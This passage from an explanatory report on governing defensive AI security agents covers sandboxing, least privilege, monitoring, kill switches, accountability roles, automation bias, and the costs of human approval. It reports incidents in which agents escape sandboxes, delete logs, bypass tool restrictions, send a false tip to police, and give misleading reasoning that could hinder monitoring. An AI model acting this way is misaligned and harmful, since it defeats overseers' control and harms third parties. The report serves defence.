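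AISI's incident shows why a team needs to repeat this exercise. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The results should go into the agent's instructions, including any "red lines" it must never cross. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the agency's reminder that an agent "does not have common sense or human traits". On long tasks, an agent may lose early instructions when software condenses its working memory, so the NCSC suggests repeating the critical ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends writing boundaries as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), which may be false.

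Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable, because agents look for other routes when it isn't. Defenders will find this difficult, because an instruction like "Remove the intruder from the network" may be impossible to carry out with the agent's tools, and nobody can be sure beforehand. A better instruction would let the agent finish by reporting that it has failed. The joint guidance has a similar rule, that agents should stop and hand uncertain cases to a person.

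A sandbox limits the damage if every other safeguard fails. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from an agent with unrestricted access to one with no outside connection and a model running on local hardware. The strictest level suits code scanning but is useless for containment, because an agent can't isolate a laptop it can't reach. For containment, a company has to block all connections by default and allow only the few the agent needs.

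A sandbox can also fail to prevent harm even when agents stay inside it. AISI's agents never broke out of theirs or attacked the institute's systems, but the sandbox had an open connection to the internet. OpenAI's models broke out through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. The NCSC likewise advises using more than one layer of isolation and regularly checking that the settings are what people think they are.

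Giving each agent its own account with few permissions limits the damage if the agent makes a mistake or someone steals the account. It also lets investigators tell the agent's actions from an employee's. The joint guidance warns about the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with little access persuades to do what they couldn't do themselves. The patching agent that deleted the logs was a confused deputy. A company can guard against this by checking who is asking at every request, not only when the agent starts, and by using separate agents to read and to act.

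A defensive agent may need powerful credentials. The NCSC wants them to expire as soon as practicable. It also suggests having a separate program add the credential to each request, so that the agent never sees it and cannot leak it or reuse it elsewhere.

**Monitoring.** Agents' misbehaviour can go undetected for days or months. AISI's agents misbehaved from 25 to 28 July before general network monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and the institute then stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and was discovered in July. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Claude had sent it 81 days earlier.

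Both organisations have since turned to monitoring that can intervene during a run. Anthropic's version blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The NCSC wants logs that nobody can alter, which would have stopped the patching agent from doing so. It also wants outsiders to be able to trace an agent's traffic to whoever runs it.

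The NCSC also suggests running agents during office hours at first and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved reliable. That is sensible, but an agent that isolates laptops is most useful at night, so the company would get the least benefit from it in the first months.

The last control is a way to stop the agent, which limits how long a failure continues. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, so the NCSC also wants companies to be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model.

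Stopping a defensive agent leaves the company less protected, perhaps in the middle of an attack. An intruder who knows this might provoke the agent into misbehaving so that somebody turns it off. Stopping the agent also doesn't reverse what it has done, so if it has isolated 60 laptops, they stay isolated until someone reconnects them. A company should therefore decide in advance what will replace the agent, perhaps the fixed quarantine rules that Hutchins recommends, and keep a list of the agent's recent actions where the agent can't change it.

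### Who answers for the agent

The joint guidance tells organisations to define who owns the risk of an agent and who answers for its errors. Five jobs need a name before an agent goes live. At the imaginary company with the payroll clerk, they might look like this:

| Job | What the person does | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Decides what the agent is for and answers for the harm it does | Head of security operations |
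| Access approver | Grants each permission and removes the ones no longer needed | The manager responsible for the system concerned |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's actions and follows up warnings | Analyst on duty |
| Incident reviewer | Finds out what went wrong and recommends changes | Someone outside the security team |
| Stopper | Halts the agent | Analyst on duty, with an IT engineer as backup |

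One person can hold several of these jobs, but some combinations are unwise. The owner wants the agent to succeed and will tend to grant it whatever access it seems to need, so somebody else should approve that access. For example, the payroll manager would be a good person to approve access to the payroll server. Somebody other than the owner should also investigate the agent's mistakes, because the owner will have caused some of them.

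The person who can stop the agent must be awake whenever it is running and must not need permission. Halting an agent wrongly for an hour usually means some extra work for analysts, but letting it misbehave for an hour while someone looks for a manager could do much more harm. The board has to say beforehand that a wrong halt is acceptable, because an analyst who expects to be blamed for one will hesitate.

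Many companies will buy a defensive agent as a service, and the supplier may run the model, keep the logs and change the software without asking the buyer. Anthropic's July incidents happened in a partner's test environment, where each side had misunderstood what the other had set up. A buyer should at least be able to cut off the agent's access without going through the supplier.

### Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

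Human approval is the safeguard people tend to choose, but it takes a lot of staff time. If a company's agents propose 600 actions a day and a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all takes 50 hours a day, or more than six eight-hour shifts. One analyst checking them all in one shift would have 48 seconds for each action and no time for other work.

Anthropic ran into this limit in the spring, when it found that it was producing training environments for its models faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and problems began to appear faster than people could review them. Some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

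Experiments with automated advice suggest that more time would not entirely solve the problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of the events that mattered, while those whose aid failed to flag those events noticed 59%. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

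Experience only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists assessed breast scans alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists judged about 80% of the scans correctly when the rating was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

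Security analysts may behave differently from students and radiologists, but the analysts in Bono's phishing trial agreed with about half of the agent's false alarms. It would be optimistic to expect them to stop much more than half of its mistaken containment requests.

People sometimes catch harmful actions that nothing else would. In AISI's case, a human maintainer rejected the malicious code even though invented people urged him or her to accept it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the chartered accountants' institute, concluded that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. AISI drew nearly the opposite conclusion, writing that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow because it rested on vigilance, with no technical barrier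 that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Training staff is still worthwhile, but AISI's first remedies were network controls and live monitoring.

How the agent presents its request probably matters too. An analyst with 48 seconds will mostly read the agent's explanation, which may be wrong. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning could make monitoring harder. It would be better to show the evidence before the explanation, much as the second agent in AIDA sees the evidence without the first agent's reasoning.

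The joint guidance suggests having a second agent approve moderate-risk actions, and adding a person only when the stakes are high. That would deal with the workload, but two agents that run on the same model may accept the same misleading evidence. Results in AISI's experiments were similar across companies, which suggests that even a different supplier's model would not be a fully independent check.

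### Approval compared with limits

A limit restricts how much damage a wrong action can do, whereas approval relies on someone judging whether the action is right. Limits work at any hour without slowing the agent much, but they can't account for something an analyst can know, such as that today is payday, unless somebody has written it into the rules.

Suppose 570 of the 600 actions are like isolating an ordinary laptop, where a mistake costs £200, and the other 30 are like changing a firewall, where a mistake costs £50,000. Suppose also that 1% of each kind are mistakes, that reviewers stop half of them, and that a reviewer costs £40 an hour.

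| Per day | 570 low-risk actions | 30 high-risk actions |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review | 47.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Cost of review | £1,900 | £100 |
| Expected loss without review | £1,140 | £15,000 |
| Loss that review prevents | £570 | £7,500 |

Reviewing the laptop isolations costs more than three times what it saves, even before counting the harm that real intruders do while their cases wait for review. Reviewing the firewall changes saves far more than it costs, but still leaves an expected loss of £7,500 a day. Few companies would accept that loss, so approval alone does not make these changes safe.

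Limiting how far each change spreads can reduce the remaining loss. If the company applies each firewall change to one of its ten offices first, and catches any mistake there, a wrong change costs £5,000 instead of £50,000. The expected loss falls to £1,500 a day with no reviewer and £750 with one. After its outage, CrowdStrike promised to release updates in stages for much the same reason. Staging is less useful when an intruder is already moving between offices, and it fails if the damage takes a week to appear.

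Limits can fail too. People misconfigure them, as Anthropic's partner did, and Claude found a way around the restrictions on one of its own tools. Anthropic therefore asks its evaluators to have a model try to escape its sandbox, under close supervision, before they rely on the sandbox. A security team could run a similar test on a copy of its network before letting an agent near live systems. The team would tell the agent to isolate a machine on the exceptions list and check that it can't.

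For a few actions, the best limit is to deny agents the permission altogether. Containing an intruder never requires deleting logs, for example, so a company could withhold that permission from its agents. Under the joint guidance, a request to delete logs would instead wait for a person's approval, and an analyst would have to notice the one bad request among 600.
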